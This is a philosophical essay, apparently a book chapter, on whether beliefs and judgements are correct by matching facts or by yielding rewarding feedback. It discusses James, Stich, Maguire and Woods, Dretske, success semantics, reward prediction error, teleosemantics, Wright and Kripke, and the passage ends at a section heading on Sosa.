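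The match standard also produces an endless series of truths. If there is a tumour, it is true that there is a tumour, and true that this is true, and so on. Nobody objects to this, because the presence of the tumour makes every statement in the series true.

A belief's usefulness doesn't settle the later steps in the same way. Suppose a patient's belief that she will recover is useful because it improves her chances. If she came to think it was helping her in this way, she would regard it as a sort of placebo and lose the benefit, so it isn't useful for her to believe that her belief is useful. On the simple reading, "I will recover" is then true, because believing it is useful. But "my belief is useful" is not true, even though her belief is useful, and a theory of truth can't allow that.

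One reply uses James's remark about banknotes. The man in the woods reaches the house and eats, and he doesn't need a further judgement to know that his hunger has gone. This stops the regress, and it is probably what James had in mind. But the meal shows only that the belief was useful that evening. People have to estimate whether a belief is useful in the long run and on the whole, and that estimate is another judgement. James needed the long run to deal with useful falsehoods, so he can't give it up to stop the regress.

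He could also say that whether a belief brings rewards is a fact, whatever anyone thinks about it. But then the judgement that a belief brings rewards is correct when it matches that fact. It would be odd to apply the match standard to judgements about rewards but not to judgements about tumours, which are usually easier to check.

In *The Meaning of Truth* (1909), James replied to Russell that he had offered good consequences as the motive behind every claim to truth, not as a test for picking out true beliefs. On this view, nobody has to calculate consequences before believing something. The patient's case remains a problem for any theory on which truth consists in having good consequences. But if consequences only explain why people care about truth, a defender of the match standard can agree with James.

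### Ranking ways of thinking

Stich's *The Fragmentation of Reason* (1990) avoids these difficulties because it doesn't identify truth with usefulness. Reisner (2016), in *Pragmatic Reasons for Belief*, credits the book with starting the contemporary debate about practical reasons for belief. He suspects the book has had less influence than one might expect because its main argument depends on controversial claims about reference and truth.

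Stich argues, roughly, that a belief is a state of someone's head, and is true or false only under some scheme that links such states to things in the world. The usual scheme links thoughts about water to H2O. A different scheme might link them to any clear liquid that quenches thirst. Someone who looked at a glass of another such liquid and thought "that's water" would then have a belief that was not true but had a rival property, which Stich would write as TRUE*. There are endlessly many such schemes. People inherited theirs from biology and culture, and Stich asks why anyone should prefer true beliefs to TRUE* ones.

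True beliefs don't always help people get what they want. A traveller who is right about when her plane leaves, for example, may catch it and die in a crash. Stich concludes that people should rank ways of thinking by how well they produce what people value, and he accepts that the ranking may differ from one person or environment to another. Moore's examples of useful false beliefs don't count against this view, because Stich never said such beliefs were true.

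The crash shows that true beliefs sometimes do harm, but it doesn't show that we would do better to aim at something else. The traveller could have aimed at beliefs that would save her only if she had known which planes were going to crash. According to Hannon and Woodard's *The Construction of Epistemic Normativity*, Hilary Kornblith made a more general argument of this kind in 1993, that whatever people want, they will pursue it more effectively if their beliefs are true.

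Stich can fairly reply that nobody can assess ways of thinking without using one, and that this is equally awkward for a philosopher who ranks them by how many truths they deliver. But someone who ranks ways of thinking by their consequences wants to know which ones really have good consequences, and would not settle for whichever opinion about the consequences benefited her most. She therefore wants the judgements behind her ranking to be true, and if Stich is right that truth is only one property among many, it is not clear why she should want this.

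### Belief as a game

Maguire and Woods begin with an example from chess. You are playing a friend, and moving your knight to f4 would be a strong move, but a passer-by threatens to punch you on the nose if you make it. A chess program such as Stockfish can score the move, but the score doesn't include the punch, and no chess scale compares a better position with a punch on the nose.

Even so, you can decide what to do by asking how much the move would improve your chances of winning and how much winning matters. You take the punch if you are playing in the world championship, but play something else if you are only passing the time.

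Maguire and Woods conclude that there are two sorts of reasons. Reasons within chess, such as the fact that a move wins material, determine which move is correct, meaning the strategically best move the rules allow. Practical reasons determine what you ought to do, all things considered, and only these have what they call authority. In one version of the game, people die every time you move, and better moves kill more of them. Still more will die if you stop playing. You ought to play the worst moves you can find, even though they are still incorrect as chess moves.

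On their view, evidence determines which belief is correct, much as the position on the board determines which move is correct. Practical reasons determine whether you ought to have the correct belief, a different one or none at all. Suppose you must cut one of two wires, and your evidence strongly suggests that cutting the green one will blow up the building. Someone offers you fifty dollars not to believe this. Your practical reason for having a correct belief about the wires is that you want to avoid an explosion. The fifty dollars should be weighed against that reason, not against the evidence, and that reason is stronger.

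Now suppose you can't reach the wires, and someone will blow up the building if you have the correct belief about the green one. Maguire and Woods think you now have more reason not to have that belief, although your evidence is the same and the belief is just as correct.

Maguire and Woods's most persuasive example compares two cases, neither of which involves a bomb or a bribe. In the first, a child is late home, and the parent has evidence that the child is in danger. The parent ought to believe it, because there may still be time to help. In the second, an attacker has killed the child, and the parent has equally good evidence that the child suffered first. That belief would be terrible to have, and the parent can no longer do anything with it. Maguire and Woods think it is not the case that the parent ought to believe it. One can agree with them and still think the belief would be correct.

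They firmly deny that a payoff can make a belief correct. But by "correct" they mean well supported by evidence, and they leave open whether a correct belief must also be true. If the trainee examined the patch carefully and judged it to be a tumour, but it is scar tissue, her judgement may be correct in their sense but is incorrect on the match standard. Their argument works equally well with truth as the standard, since a threat to the trainee changes neither her evidence nor the patch. Either way, they deny that correctness has authority, in that a belief's correctness is never enough by itself to establish that anyone ought to have it.

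Reisner points out that getting from "correct" to "ought" requires showing that correctness supplies reasons for belief and that nothing else does. In 2016 he knew of no serious attempt to show this. He imagines a farmer whose wheat is growing at the expected rate. In one field, aliens are adding and removing molecules to make the wheat look normal, using technology that no human could detect. If people ought to believe exactly what is true, the farmer ought to believe in the aliens, despite having no evidence for them. Most readers will think he ought not to, although the belief would be true.

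Susanna Rinard, whose work Maguire and Woods discuss, assesses belief and action by the same standard, and suspects that a separate standard for belief is a philosopher's invention. Evidence that a shop is closed normally gives you a practical reason to believe that it is closed, because otherwise you may waste a journey. Maguire and Woods think that a person who believes against the evidence has made a kind of mistake, even if she believes as she ought. Rinard told them in correspondence that she still disagreed with them about this. She can still call the person's belief false or unsupported, as Papineau would, so she doesn't have to say that nothing is wrong with it.

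Maguire and Woods admit that their view has startling results. It suggests that if someone offers you enough money to believe something, no matter what it is, you go against reason if you don't believe it. Selim Berker found another odd result. Suppose it would be very painful to believe that your partner is unfaithful and slightly painful to suspend judgement, and you have a mild practical reason to be accurate. When the evidence of an affair is weak, you may believe there is none. When the evidence is evenly balanced, you must suspend judgement. When it becomes strong, believing in the affair is too painful, and suspending judgement is no longer accurate enough to justify the discomfort, so the added evidence makes it permissible again to believe there is no affair. Maguire and Woods reply that this would be absurd as a claim about what the evidence supports, but not as a claim about what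 you ought to believe all things considered.

### Evidence that nobody wanted

Thomas Kelly argued in 2003 that believing rationally is not a matter of taking the means to one's goals. Hannon and Woodard illustrate the argument with Max, who missed the last episode of his favourite series and plans to watch it tonight. A colleague shouts that Max's favourite character has died. The news is useless to Max and will spoil his evening, but he now has a reason to believe it, which he would not have if his reasons for belief came from his goals.

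Chess is different because a player who loses interest in winning can stop playing, and the strength of a move then no longer matters to her. Max, however, can't avoid what his colleague's shouting indicates by not caring how the series ends.

Instrumentalists explain the norms of belief by their usefulness. Some say that every true belief has a little value of its own, which Hannon and Woodard find implausible. Kornblith argues that whatever people want, they need reliable ways of forming beliefs to get it. But suppose someone decides, on no evidence, that Central Park contains 1,765,920 blades of grass. He has broken a norm of belief, and it is hard to see which of his goals this will hinder.

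Others defend following the evidence as a general policy. They hold that people should follow the evidence even when doing so doesn't serve their goals, because it usually does. Hannon and Woodard object by comparing the policy to a generally reliable map. If you have good reason to think the map will lead you astray today, its general reliability gives you no reason to follow it today.

Their own answer is that the norms serve everyone's goals together. People constantly rely on what others tell them, and testimony is more trustworthy if everyone follows the same rules of evidence, whether or not the rules suit them. In their example, Alexei has very good evidence that his wife is having an affair, but he convinces himself that she is faithful because otherwise he would turn cold towards her and lose her. Other people have an interest in holding him to the same rules.

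This explains well why a community would criticise Alexei, but it does less to show that he has a reason to believe his evidence, particularly if he never intends to tell anyone what he thinks about his wife. The map raises the same difficulty for a community's policy as for an individual's.

Maguire and Woods agree with Kelly that the evidence makes it correct for Max to believe that the character has died, and that his wish to enjoy the episode doesn't weaken that evidence. They deny only that he ought to believe it. Their best example is a couple who don't want to know the sex of their baby until the birth, when a nurse lets slip a clue. If the couple somehow avoid forming the belief, it is hard to say that they ought to have formed it.

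### Bad chess and irrational belief

In the blog post *Why Belief is No Game*, Chappell (2021) argues that chess is the wrong comparison for belief. Someone who plays badly to save the world makes no mistake and is not at all irrational. If saving the world instead requires her to take a pill that makes her believe something absurd, she is right to take it, but the resulting belief is still irrational. Chappell concludes that evidence can make a belief rational, whereas facts about the board can't by themselves make it rational to play a move.

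Chappell also objects to Maguire and Woods's claim that a person who breaks a professional code for excellent reasons is still liable to professional criticism. He thinks that anyone who criticised her for breaking the code to save the world would be a fetishist about rules. Maguire and Woods reply that "liable" means only that the criticism would be correct by the profession's standards, not that anyone ought to make it. This removes the absurdity, but it leaves the contrast between the pill and the chess game.

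The contrast between the chess player and the person who took the pill is smaller than it looks. The chess player who throws a game can still see the good moves, whereas the pill has damaged the other person's ability to think. If the chess player took a pill that made him blind to good moves, something would have gone wrong with him as a chess player, however wise he was to take it. Chappell's remaining point is that people can give up chess but can't give up having beliefs, so a failure at believing is a failure in anyone.

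Chappell's last case is more damaging. Someone believes what the evidence supports, although this will have disastrous results. She would gladly believe otherwise, but she has no pill or other way to change her mind. Maguire and Woods seem to have to say that she fails to believe as she ought. Chappell finds this absurd, because she is perfectly rational and merely unlucky. They could reply that nobody ought to do what she can't, and they accept that their verdicts on such cases depend on whether that principle is true. But then practical reasons will settle what people ought to believe much less often than Maguire and Woods claim, since people can rarely believe something just because believing it would have good results.

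### Practical reasons and rational belief

Evidentialists such as Shah and Kelly argued that there could be no practical reasons for belief. In *Against the newer evidentialists*, Thorstad describes a newer group, including Maguire, Woods and David Christensen, who grant, at least for the sake of argument, that practical reasons can sometimes make it rational to believe against the evidence. They add that there is also a separate, epistemic kind of rationality, on which practical reasons have no bearing.

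Christensen's argument resembles the regress against James. Suppose it is rational to hold whichever belief best serves your ends. Somebody has to work out which belief that is, and their answer depends on what they take for granted. Christensen imagines Charlie, who eats a bar of soap every morning and is sick every time. Today Charlie believes that from now on soap will taste great and improve his health. If we go by Charlie's own beliefs, it is rational for him to believe that today's bar will taste great. If we go by what it would be rational for him to believe, we have used rational belief to define rational belief. Christensen instead goes by what Charlie's evidence supports, and being sick every morning does not support Charlie's belief about soap.

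Thorstad accepts this but denies that it reveals a second kind of rationality. Philosophers who assess beliefs by their expected consequences have long used evidence to work out what the consequences will be. He also objects that most people take rationality to have authority and value, whereas the standard in Maguire and Woods has no authority of its own. He would rather say they have described evidential support, or what it is fitting to believe.

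Some of this is a disagreement over what to call "rational". But Thorstad and Christensen agree on a limit to the feedback standard: anyone who assesses beliefs by their expected results must first estimate those results from the evidence, regardless of what it would benefit her to believe.

Fogal, in *Reasons and Belief*, partly agrees with both evidentialists and pragmatists. Suppose a demon threatens to torture your family for ever unless you believe that 2 + 2 = 5. Fogal thinks the threat is a genuine reason to be in that state, just as there are reasons to be free of debt or to have lower blood pressure. Evidence is different because it calls for a response. If a famous mathematician announces on 1 April that she has proved that 2 + 2 = 5, an unwary reader has a slight reason to become a little more confident that it does. People can't normally form a belief in response to a threat,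 so the demon's threat affects what they should do about their beliefs, such as looking for a hypnotist, but not what it is rational for them to believe here and now.

Fogal, following work by Quanbeck and Worsnip, allows for exceptions when the evidence permits more than one attitude. Practical considerations may then decide between those attitudes. Suppose the trainee's evidence supports a credence of 0.9 that a patch is harmless. She might reasonably treat the question as settled or keep it open. The harm a missed cancer would do is a good reason to keep it open and ask for another image, but not to lower her credence.

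## The view that feedback fixes what a judgement is about

The match standard applies only to a judgement that already has a content. Shah and Velleman left open how beliefs get their content, and Stich's doubts about truth began with the many possible schemes for linking mental states to things in the world. Several philosophers think that a history of reward or success provides the link, and that the facts then determine whether a state is correct on a particular occasion.

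Teleological theories of mental content need to explain how a mental state can be mistaken. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Teleological Theories of Mental Content* gives the example of glimpsing crumpled paper blowing down the street and taking it for a cat. The paper caused your mental state, but the state was about a cat, so you were mistaken. If a state were always about whatever caused it, this kind of mistake would be impossible.

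Teleological theories explain content by function. One function of the pineal gland, a small gland in the brain, is to secrete the hormone melatonin, and it keeps this function even when it is too diseased to secrete any. On the usual account, it has the function because earlier glands secreted melatonin and natural selection favoured them for it. Likewise, a state in the head might have the function of occurring when a cat is there, and so be wrong when paper triggers it. Papineau pointed out that a function of this kind imposes no obligations.

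### How reward gives a state its job

The American philosopher Fred Dretske applied this idea to learning within a single animal's lifetime, most fully in *Explaining Behavior* (1988). Suppose a rat lives in a cage with a lever and a loudspeaker, and a brain state, C, occurs in the rat when the loudspeaker plays a low tone.

In Dretske's sense, C indicates the tone if, under the normal conditions of the cage, the probability that the tone is playing when C occurs is 1. Smoke indicates fire in the same way. Indication can't be mistaken, because if C occurs without the tone, it doesn't indicate the tone. So C doesn't yet represent anything, since anything that can represent can also misrepresent.

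An experimenter now sets the lever to deliver food only while the tone is playing. At first the rat presses at random. The presses it makes while C is active bring food, and eventually C causes the rat to press. Dretske calls this recruitment. Many other states of the rat's brain could have come to control its paw, and C did so because it indicated the tone. If a state that occurred regardless of the tone had controlled the paw, most of the presses it caused would have brought no food.

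Dretske distinguishes what triggers a press from what explains why C leads to pressing at all. The tone triggers a press, as a finger on a switch turns on a lamp. The training is what he calls a structuring cause, like the work of the electrician who wired the switch to the lamp years ago.

C came to control the lever because it indicated the tone, so indicating the tone is now its function. Nobody has to assign C this function, as a designer does for the sensor in a thermostat. C now represents the tone and can also misrepresent it.

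A month later a door hinge squeaks and sets off C. There is no tone, so C is wrong. The rat presses, and a fault in the dispenser releases a pellet. C is still wrong despite the reward, because it got its content from the training and one stray pellet doesn't change that. If pressing after a squeak kept producing pellets for weeks, C might acquire a different function, and responding to a squeak would no longer be a mistake. Dretske's account gives no exact point at which this would happen.

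His definition of indication is strict. If a single squeak had set off C under the normal conditions of training, C would never have indicated the tone. Figdor notes in *Shannon + Friston = Content* that more recent theories require only a probabilistic relation between a signal and what it carries information about. This is more realistic, since animals learn from imperfect cues. But C also has a probabilistic relation to squeaks, so these theories need another way to pick out the tone.

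Dretske also wanted C's content to explain why the rat presses the lever. But C gets its content by coming to control the pressing, so it isn't obvious how the content could explain that control. Dretske answers that C already indicated the tone before the training, and that this earlier relation explains why C came to control the pressing. Lynne Rudder Baker argued that the theory is circular, and Richardson (1996) defends it against her in *Meaning, Functions, and the Promise of Indicator Semantics*. Even if the earlier relation were the whole explanation, C could still be wrong about the tone.

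An effect can keep a behaviour going without giving it a function. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a counterexample that Larry Wright conceded to his influential analysis of function. A man grips a pole, electricity runs through him, and the current stops him from letting go. His grip continues because it lets the current through, but that is not its function. Wright later required the effect to be beneficial. Anyone who derives content from feedback therefore has to say which feedback determines content, which is easier for food given to a hungry rat than for a supervisor's praise.

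### Success semantics

Frank Ramsey suggested another link between content and success in *Facts and Propositions* (1927). He imagined a chicken that avoids a certain sort of caterpillar after unpleasant experiences with it. Avoiding the caterpillars is useful if and only if they are poisonous, so Ramsey was willing to say the chicken believes they are poisonous. J. T. Whyte developed the idea in *Success Semantics* (1990), proposing that a belief's truth condition is whatever guarantees that the actions the belief causes will fulfil the desires behind them.

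Suppose Anna believes there is beer in the fridge. If she is thirsty, she goes to the fridge, and if she wants her guest to have a beer, she tells him to look there. Both plans succeed only if there is beer in the fridge, so that is the truth condition of her belief.

This resembles James's theory, but James used success to explain what truth is, while Whyte uses it to identify the condition a belief must meet to be true. Whether the belief meets that condition then depends on the fridge. *Teleosemantics* (2016) analyses animal signals in a similar way, using terms that Ruth Millikan introduced. The behaviour of the monkeys that respond to a call determines the call's truth condition. If they respond by climbing trees, and climbing helps them survive when a leopard is near, then the call is true only when a leopard is near. A monkey that climbs a tree after a false alarm may benefit by finding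 ripe fruit, but the call is still false.

One objection is that the proposal is circular. An action succeeds when it fulfils a desire, and beer fulfils Anna's desire because it is a desire for beer. Whyte therefore explains the content of her belief by assuming the content of her desire. He could define a desire's content as whatever the desire would lead her to bring about if her beliefs were true, but that definition assumes the content of her beliefs.

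In *The Normal Rewards of Success* (1991), Whyte replies by explaining the content of desires in terms of reward. Roughly, a desire is for the result that normally ends the desire and reinforces the behaviour that produced that result. When Anna wants a beer, drinking one does both, whereas a blow to the head would only end the desire. This breaks the circle for thirst and hunger, but it is less convincing for a man who wants his grandchildren to prosper after his death, since their prosperity can't reinforce anything he does. Papineau's view that each desire has the biological function of producing a certain result also breaks the circle, though it needs extending to cover desires as recent as wanting to see Tottenham win.

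Actions can also succeed by luck. Anna goes to the fridge for a beer and finds it empty, but there is one on the counter beside it, so she gets what she wanted even though her belief that there was beer in the fridge was false. Whyte can answer that a belief's truth condition has to guarantee success. Anna's belief would still fail her if she planned for a guest to take a beer from the fridge while she was out.

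True beliefs can also lead to failure. Anna may be right that there is beer in the fridge but find the door jammed. The usual reply is that she also believed the door would open, and that her beliefs guarantee success only if all of them are true. But Robert Brandom objected that people fail through ignorance as well as error. An earthquake could stop Anna on her way to the kitchen even if she had no beliefs about earthquakes. One could credit her with a general belief that nothing would get in her way, but then the guarantee amounts to little more than that she will succeed if nothing makes her fail.

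Replying to critics of his book *Representation in Cognitive Science*, Nicholas Shea (2021) argues that representing things correctly explains why behaviour succeeds, rather than guaranteeing that it will, and that misrepresenting them explains why it fails. People with delusions, for example, run into trouble partly because they are so wrong about the world. This approach accounts better for luck, because Anna succeeds due to the beer on the counter, not her belief about the fridge. Shea also separates success from goodness. Catching a child who falls off a climbing frame and stabbing someone in the heart can both be successful actions that depend on accurate representations.

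Shea's theory in *Representation in Cognitive Science* (2018) concerns simpler states, such as those that guide a hand towards a cup. He sets aside beliefs, desires and anything conscious, and doesn't claim to have explained what judgements are about. The book opens with a remark by Martin Davies that correlation and function might account for the simpler states but probably not for beliefs. A radiologist's judgement depends on what she has read and on what her colleagues would accept as a reason, so its content may depend on much more than a history of reward.

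### When the feedback signal is itself wrong

Some learning systems contain a signal that represents the difference between feedback and what the learner expected. Suppose an animal expects a lever to deliver 0.8 units of juice on average, and this time it delivers 1. The difference, 1 − 0.8 = +0.2, is the reward prediction error. The animal then raises its expectation by a fraction of the error, called the learning rate. With a learning rate of 0.1, its new expectation is 0.8 + 0.1 × 0.2 = 0.82. If the lever had delivered nothing, the error would have been −0.8 and the new expectation 0.72.

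Brains seem to do something like this. In the 1990s Wolfram Schultz and colleagues recorded from neurons that release dopamine in monkeys that had learned that a sound or flash came about a second before a squirt of juice. The neurons fired more when juice came without the cue. When the cue came first, they fired more at the cue and did not respond to the juice. If the juice then failed to arrive, their firing dropped. So the neurons were not simply registering reward. Gardner, Schoenbaum and Gershman point to evidence that dopamine neurons also signal errors about sensory events unrelated to reward.

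Shea (2012), in *Reward Prediction Error Signals are Meta-Representational*, argues that the error signal represents something about the content of another representation. In the example, it represents the animal's expectation as differing from the current feedback by +0.2. It also works as an instruction to raise the expectation in proportion. A 2014 blog post with the same title compares the signal to a remark about a price tag. If I say that the tag came from a dot-matrix printer, I am talking about the tag but not its content, whereas if I say that the price is lower than last week's, I am talking about its content, just as the error signal is about the content of an expectation.

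Shea's test is whether the signal has a correctness condition that involves another representation's content. A signal of +0.2 is correct if and only if the reward exceeded the expectation by 0.2. Suppose noise in the neurons produces a signal of +0.3 instead, so the animal raises its expectation to 0.83. If the lever's average reward is really 0.9, the faulty signal has brought the expectation closer to that average than an accurate one would have. The signal is still incorrect, because the reward exceeded the expectation by only 0.2.

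An accurate signal can also make an expectation worse. Suppose the lever delivers 1 unit of reward four times in five and nothing otherwise, so that the average is 0.8. The animal's expectation of 0.8 was right, but a reward of 1 produces a correct error signal and moves the expectation to 0.82. Such changes cancel out on average, since 0.8 × 0.02 − 0.2 × 0.08 = 0. The blog post describes the signal as showing whether the expectation was correct, too low or too high, which is too strong when rewards vary by chance. Shea's own wording avoids the problem because it mentions only a difference from the current feedback.

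The correction may even come from a later prediction rather than a reward. Haas, in *Reinforcement learning*, explains a common method with a weather forecast. On Monday the forecaster gives a 90% chance of rain on Saturday, and on Tuesday only 60%. She lowers Monday's figure at once, without waiting for Saturday. If it does rain, she has moved Monday's forecast in the wrong direction, even though she was right to correct it using Tuesday's.

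Figdor accepts that error signals have content but denies that they represent anything. A belief should match the world and sometimes fails to, whereas an error signal should encode a failure to match. She therefore calls it an evaluation, which the brain uses to adjust its predictions. An evaluation can still be wrong, and she calls a signal pessimistic if it exaggerates the actual difference and optimistic if it understates it. Shea and Figdor would agree that +0.3 was the wrong signal because the actual difference was only 0.2.

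### "Fly", "food" or "whatever gets rewarded"

A frog snaps at flies, but also at small lead pellets that someone flicks past it. The brain state that makes it snap helped frogs in the past because the thing in front of them was a fly, was food and was small, dark and moving. Snapping at it also brought a reward. This history alone doesn't obviously show which of these the state is about, and the answer affects when the frog is right.

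| What passes the frog | "Fly" | "Food" | "Small, dark, moving thing" | "Whatever gets rewarded" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| An ordinary fly | correct | correct | correct | correct |
| A poisonous fly | correct | incorrect | correct | incorrect |
| A lead pellet | incorrect | incorrect | correct | incorrect |
| A lead pellet, after which someone feeds the frog | incorrect | incorrect | correct | correct |

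PhilPapers' *Teleological accounts of mental content* calls this indeterminacy the main objection to explaining content by function. The philosopher Frances Egan goes further in a comment on the blog post *Was Psychosemantics a Failure?*, saying that none of the theories based on information or function yields contents as precise as those we assume mental representations have.

Defenders disagree about what the frog's state means. Millikan says it means food, because food is what the rest of the frog needs if its snapping is to do any good. Karen Neander says it means a small, dark, moving thing, because that is what the frog's visual system has the function of responding to. On Neander's view, the frog sees the pellet correctly and is only unlucky that the pellet isn't edible.

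Dretske thought that learning could narrow down what a state is about. If an animal can detect something in only one way, we have little reason to say that its state is about the thing rather than the cue. But the trainee radiologist can arrive at "tumour" from ragged edges, tiny specks of calcium or a change since last year's scan, and next year she may learn a sign that nobody has described yet. Her state isn't about any fixed list of signs, because the list keeps growing, and the signs all have in common that they indicate a tumour.

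Under the last column of the table, this position would become the same as the feedback standard. If the trainee's "tumour" meant "my supervisor will praise this", she would be correct whenever he praised her, and the patch would affect whether she was correct only by influencing his praise.

One reply is that this content wouldn't explain the trainee's success. Shea wants to explain why behaviour succeeds. We learn something if we say that the frog got a meal because there was a fly in front of it, but not if we say that its snap was rewarded because it faced something rewarding to snap at. This reply is weaker in the trainee's case, since her supervisor may have praised her precisely because he likes the word "tumour".

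Success semantics has a better answer in her case. She uses her judgement for more than getting praise. She may ask for a biopsy, warn the patient, or persuade her own sister to have a similar patch examined. If the patch is harmless, these actions fail or are unnecessary, whatever her supervisor thinks. A condition that explains the success of all these actions has to concern the tissue. But if she only ever used the word to please him, we would have much less reason to say it was about tumours.

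In the talk slides *Evidentialism about Reward*, de Font-Reaulx (2026) argues that an animal's value states aren't about the reward signal. He compares this signal to the one from the retina, which helps you see how far away an object is but isn't what you see. On his account, reward signals are evidence the mind uses to estimate a quantity he calls basic value. Pressing a button that stimulates your own reward system would then produce misleading evidence, much like an optical illusion. If basic value depended on healthy eating but the signal responded to sugar, the evidence would mislead all the time, and a learner would never arrive at the right estimates.

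This prevents the collapse only if the estimates have something to be right about. De Font-Reaulx defines basic value by its role in the mind, as whatever quantity regulates motivation. He imagines Kurt, who pursues holiness, and says we can explain Kurt's psychology even if nothing in the world is holy. He leaves open whether anything makes Kurt's estimates accurate.

Systematically bad feedback is a problem for everyone who holds this view. Suppose all the trainee's supervisors praised her for writing "suspicious" under ordinary dense tissue. If their praise gave the word its content, then "suspicious" in her reports may cover dense tissue, and she is not mistaken to use it there. We would rather say that they taught her to be wrong. Her word "tumour" is less vulnerable to this problem, because pathologists and textbooks also fix how people use it. A frog has no such community to fix what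 its perceptions are about, and the fitness-beats-truth theorem supposedly shows that evolution favours perceptions tuned to payoffs over accurate ones. The question of what a state is about also arises for language models trained on people's ratings.

### Where no fact comes before the response

In the examples so far, there was a tone, a fly or a tumour for the judgement to be about. An umpire in an old baseball story says that pitches are nothing until he calls them, and if that is true, he can't call one wrongly.

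An umpire can be wrong about whether a pitch was a strike. A pitch that the batter lets pass is a strike if the ball goes through a certain zone above home plate, and whether it did is settled before the umpire makes the call. In *The Concept of Law* (1961), the legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart points out that a scorer may have the final word and still be mistaken. He contrasts this with a game he calls "scorer's discretion", in which the score is whatever the scorer decides. In 2026 Major League Baseball began letting players challenge ball and strike calls, which a camera system then checks. These challenges would be pointless if baseball were a game of scorer's discretion.

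Fashion does depend on people's responses. Wide trousers are in fashion because enough people wear and admire them, and there is no further fact that all those people could have missed. But a shop's buyer who judges that they are in fashion can still be wrong, because the fact depends on other people's responses and not on hers. She will find out when the trousers don't sell. Only someone influential enough to make trousers fashionable by praising them can help make their own judgement true.

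Colour is a harder case. In Plato's *Euthyphro*, Socrates asks whether the gods love what is pious because it is pious, or whether it is pious because they love it. The British philosopher Crispin Wright, in *Truth and Objectivity* (1992), asks the same kind of question about people's best verdicts, the ones they give in ideal conditions. Someone with normal eyesight who looks carefully at a tomato in daylight will judge it red if and only if it is red. Her verdict may track the tomato's colour, or the tomato may count as red because people like her judge it red in those conditions.

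Best verdicts would match the facts on either explanation, so the match can't settle which is right. Wright therefore examines the ideal conditions themselves. We have to be able to describe them without just saying "whatever it takes to get the answer right", and without assuming the facts that the verdicts are supposed to determine. He thinks shape fails this test. To judge an object's shape well, you have to look at it from several positions, and its shape must not change as you move around it, so the conditions for a good verdict already include a fact about shape. A single look in good light can be enough to judge colour, so Wright thinks best verdicts about colour help to determine what colour things are.

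Philosophers who identify colour with the way a surface reflects light would disagree, since surfaces reflected light before anyone had eyes. But even if Wright is correct, a woman who judges a blue car to be black under a yellow street lamp is mistaken, whether or not friends standing under the same lamp agree with her.

The problem also arises for moral judgements. Expressivists hold that someone who judges that eating meat is wrong is expressing an attitude such as disapproval rather than describing the world. They therefore can't begin by saying that a moral judgement is correct when it matches a moral fact. In *Fallibility without Facts*, Gamester (2022) considers the deliberately silly proposal that a moral judgement is correct if and only if I agree with it, which would mean that my own moral judgements could never be mistaken.

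Simon Blackburn suggested a better answer, which is that I can think I may be wrong about eating meat because I might change my mind if I were better informed, more imaginative or more consistent. But it seems possible for an opinion to survive every such improvement and still be mistaken. Andy Egan added that, on Blackburn's proposal, I can suppose that your fully improved opinion is wrong, but not that mine is. Gamester defends a version of the proposal and answers Egan by arguing that when reasonable moral outlooks disagree at the most basic level, it may be indeterminate which is correct.

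In *Philosophical Investigations* (1953), Ludwig Wittgenstein imagines a man who writes "S" in a diary whenever he has a certain sensation. The man has only his own impression to go on in judging whether today's sensation is the same as yesterday's. Whatever seems right to him will be right, and Wittgenstein says this only means that "here we can't talk about 'right'". A standard must be something a person could fail to meet, and this counts against both the umpire's boast and "correct if I agree".

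Saul Kripke developed this into a problem about all rules in *Wittgenstein on Rules and Private Language* (1982). Suppose you have never added numbers as large as 57, and you answer 125 when someone asks you for 68 + 57. A sceptic suggests that by "plus" you have always meant "quus", which gives the same results as addition for numbers below 57 and otherwise gives 5. All your past answers fit both rules, and so does every tick a teacher gave you. Being disposed to answer 125 doesn't make that answer correct, because people are also disposed to make mistakes in long sums.

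On Kripke's reading, Wittgenstein accepts that no fact about you alone shows which rule you meant. We can still talk of right and wrong answers because you belong to a community whose members mostly agree. Other people count a child as adding once her answers match theirs often enough, and correct her if she says that 68 + 57 is 5. An answer can therefore seem right to her and still be wrong. But Kripke denies that the right answer to a sum is, by definition, the one nearly everyone would give. There would be no practice of adding without general agreement, but it doesn't follow that 68 + 57 would be 126 if everyone said so.

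## Whether an outward response is correct only through the judgement behind it

A child who says that 68 + 57 is 126 has given a wrong answer. The match standard, as philosophers usually state it, is about what she judges, and how it applies to what she says or does is a further question. On one natural view, an answer or an act is correct, in the sense of matching the fact, only because it expresses a correct judgement. Considered simply as an act, it may be wise or foolish and earn a reward or a scolding, but it can't be correct in that sense. If this view is right, the feedback standard is a reasonable way to assess responses, and it goes wrong only when people extend it to the judgements behind them.

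The view is easiest to accept for bodily movements. A woman walking through long grass jumps back from a curved shape. Her jump isn't true or false. If we say she was right to jump, we may mean that there was a snake, in which case we are assessing what she took the shape to be. Or we may mean that jumping was sensible, which it could have been even if the shape was a garden hose.

McGrath (2022), in *A limitation on agency in judgment*, gives a reason to treat speech in the same way. Suppose someone wants to say something true, reads a story in the *New York Times* and repeats it. The story supports her assertion only because it first convinced her that the claim was true, or at least likely. A liar uses evidence in the same way. He sees that the bridge is closed, believes it, and tells you that it is open. McGrath thinks all actions with an aim work like this. If you want to go to the best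 café in town and your friend Eve recommends Blueprint, you will go there on her word only if it makes you think that Blueprint is, or may well be, the best, and not if you think she is joking.

So evidence supports what people say through what they believe, but it doesn't follow that the truth of their words also depends on their beliefs, and some familiar cases suggest that it doesn't.

### True words without a true judgement

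In Jean-Paul Sartre's story *The Wall* (1939), a prisoner tells his captors that a comrade is hiding in the cemetery. He thinks the man is somewhere else and wants to make fools of them. But the comrade has moved to the cemetery, and his captors find him there. The prisoner's statement was true even though his judgement about where the man was hiding was false.

A student who believes that the earth is six thousand years old may write "about 4.5 billion" in a geology exam because she wants to pass. A quiz contestant who guesses that the world's population is above 7 billion may win. The philosopher Robert Brandom imagines a parrot trained to squawk "That's red" reliably at red things. The parrot doesn't know that a red thing is coloured or that it isn't green, so it is hard to say that it judges anything to be red.

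If a response were correct only because it expressed a correct judgement, none of these four would be correct. Yet the examiner makes no mistake when she ticks the student's answer. A defender of the view can say that she is marking the words. English speakers have given the sentence its meaning, and the age of the earth determines whether it is true, whatever the student thinks. This reply is sensible, but it gives up the original claim. A sentence gets its content from the language rather than from the speaker's state of mind, so the match standard applies to it directly.

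A statement can also be false when the judgement behind it is true. A trainee radiologist who knows that the tumour is in the left breast may type "right" in her report, which is all the surgeon has.

These cases are consistent with a narrower claim, that whether a speaker is right about something depends on her judgement, even though the truth of her words doesn't. The student's answer is right, but she isn't right about the age of the earth, and the prisoner wasn't right about his comrade. And a jump, unlike a sentence, has no linguistic meaning, so only the judgement that led to it can be compared with the facts.

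### Sosa on judging and guessing

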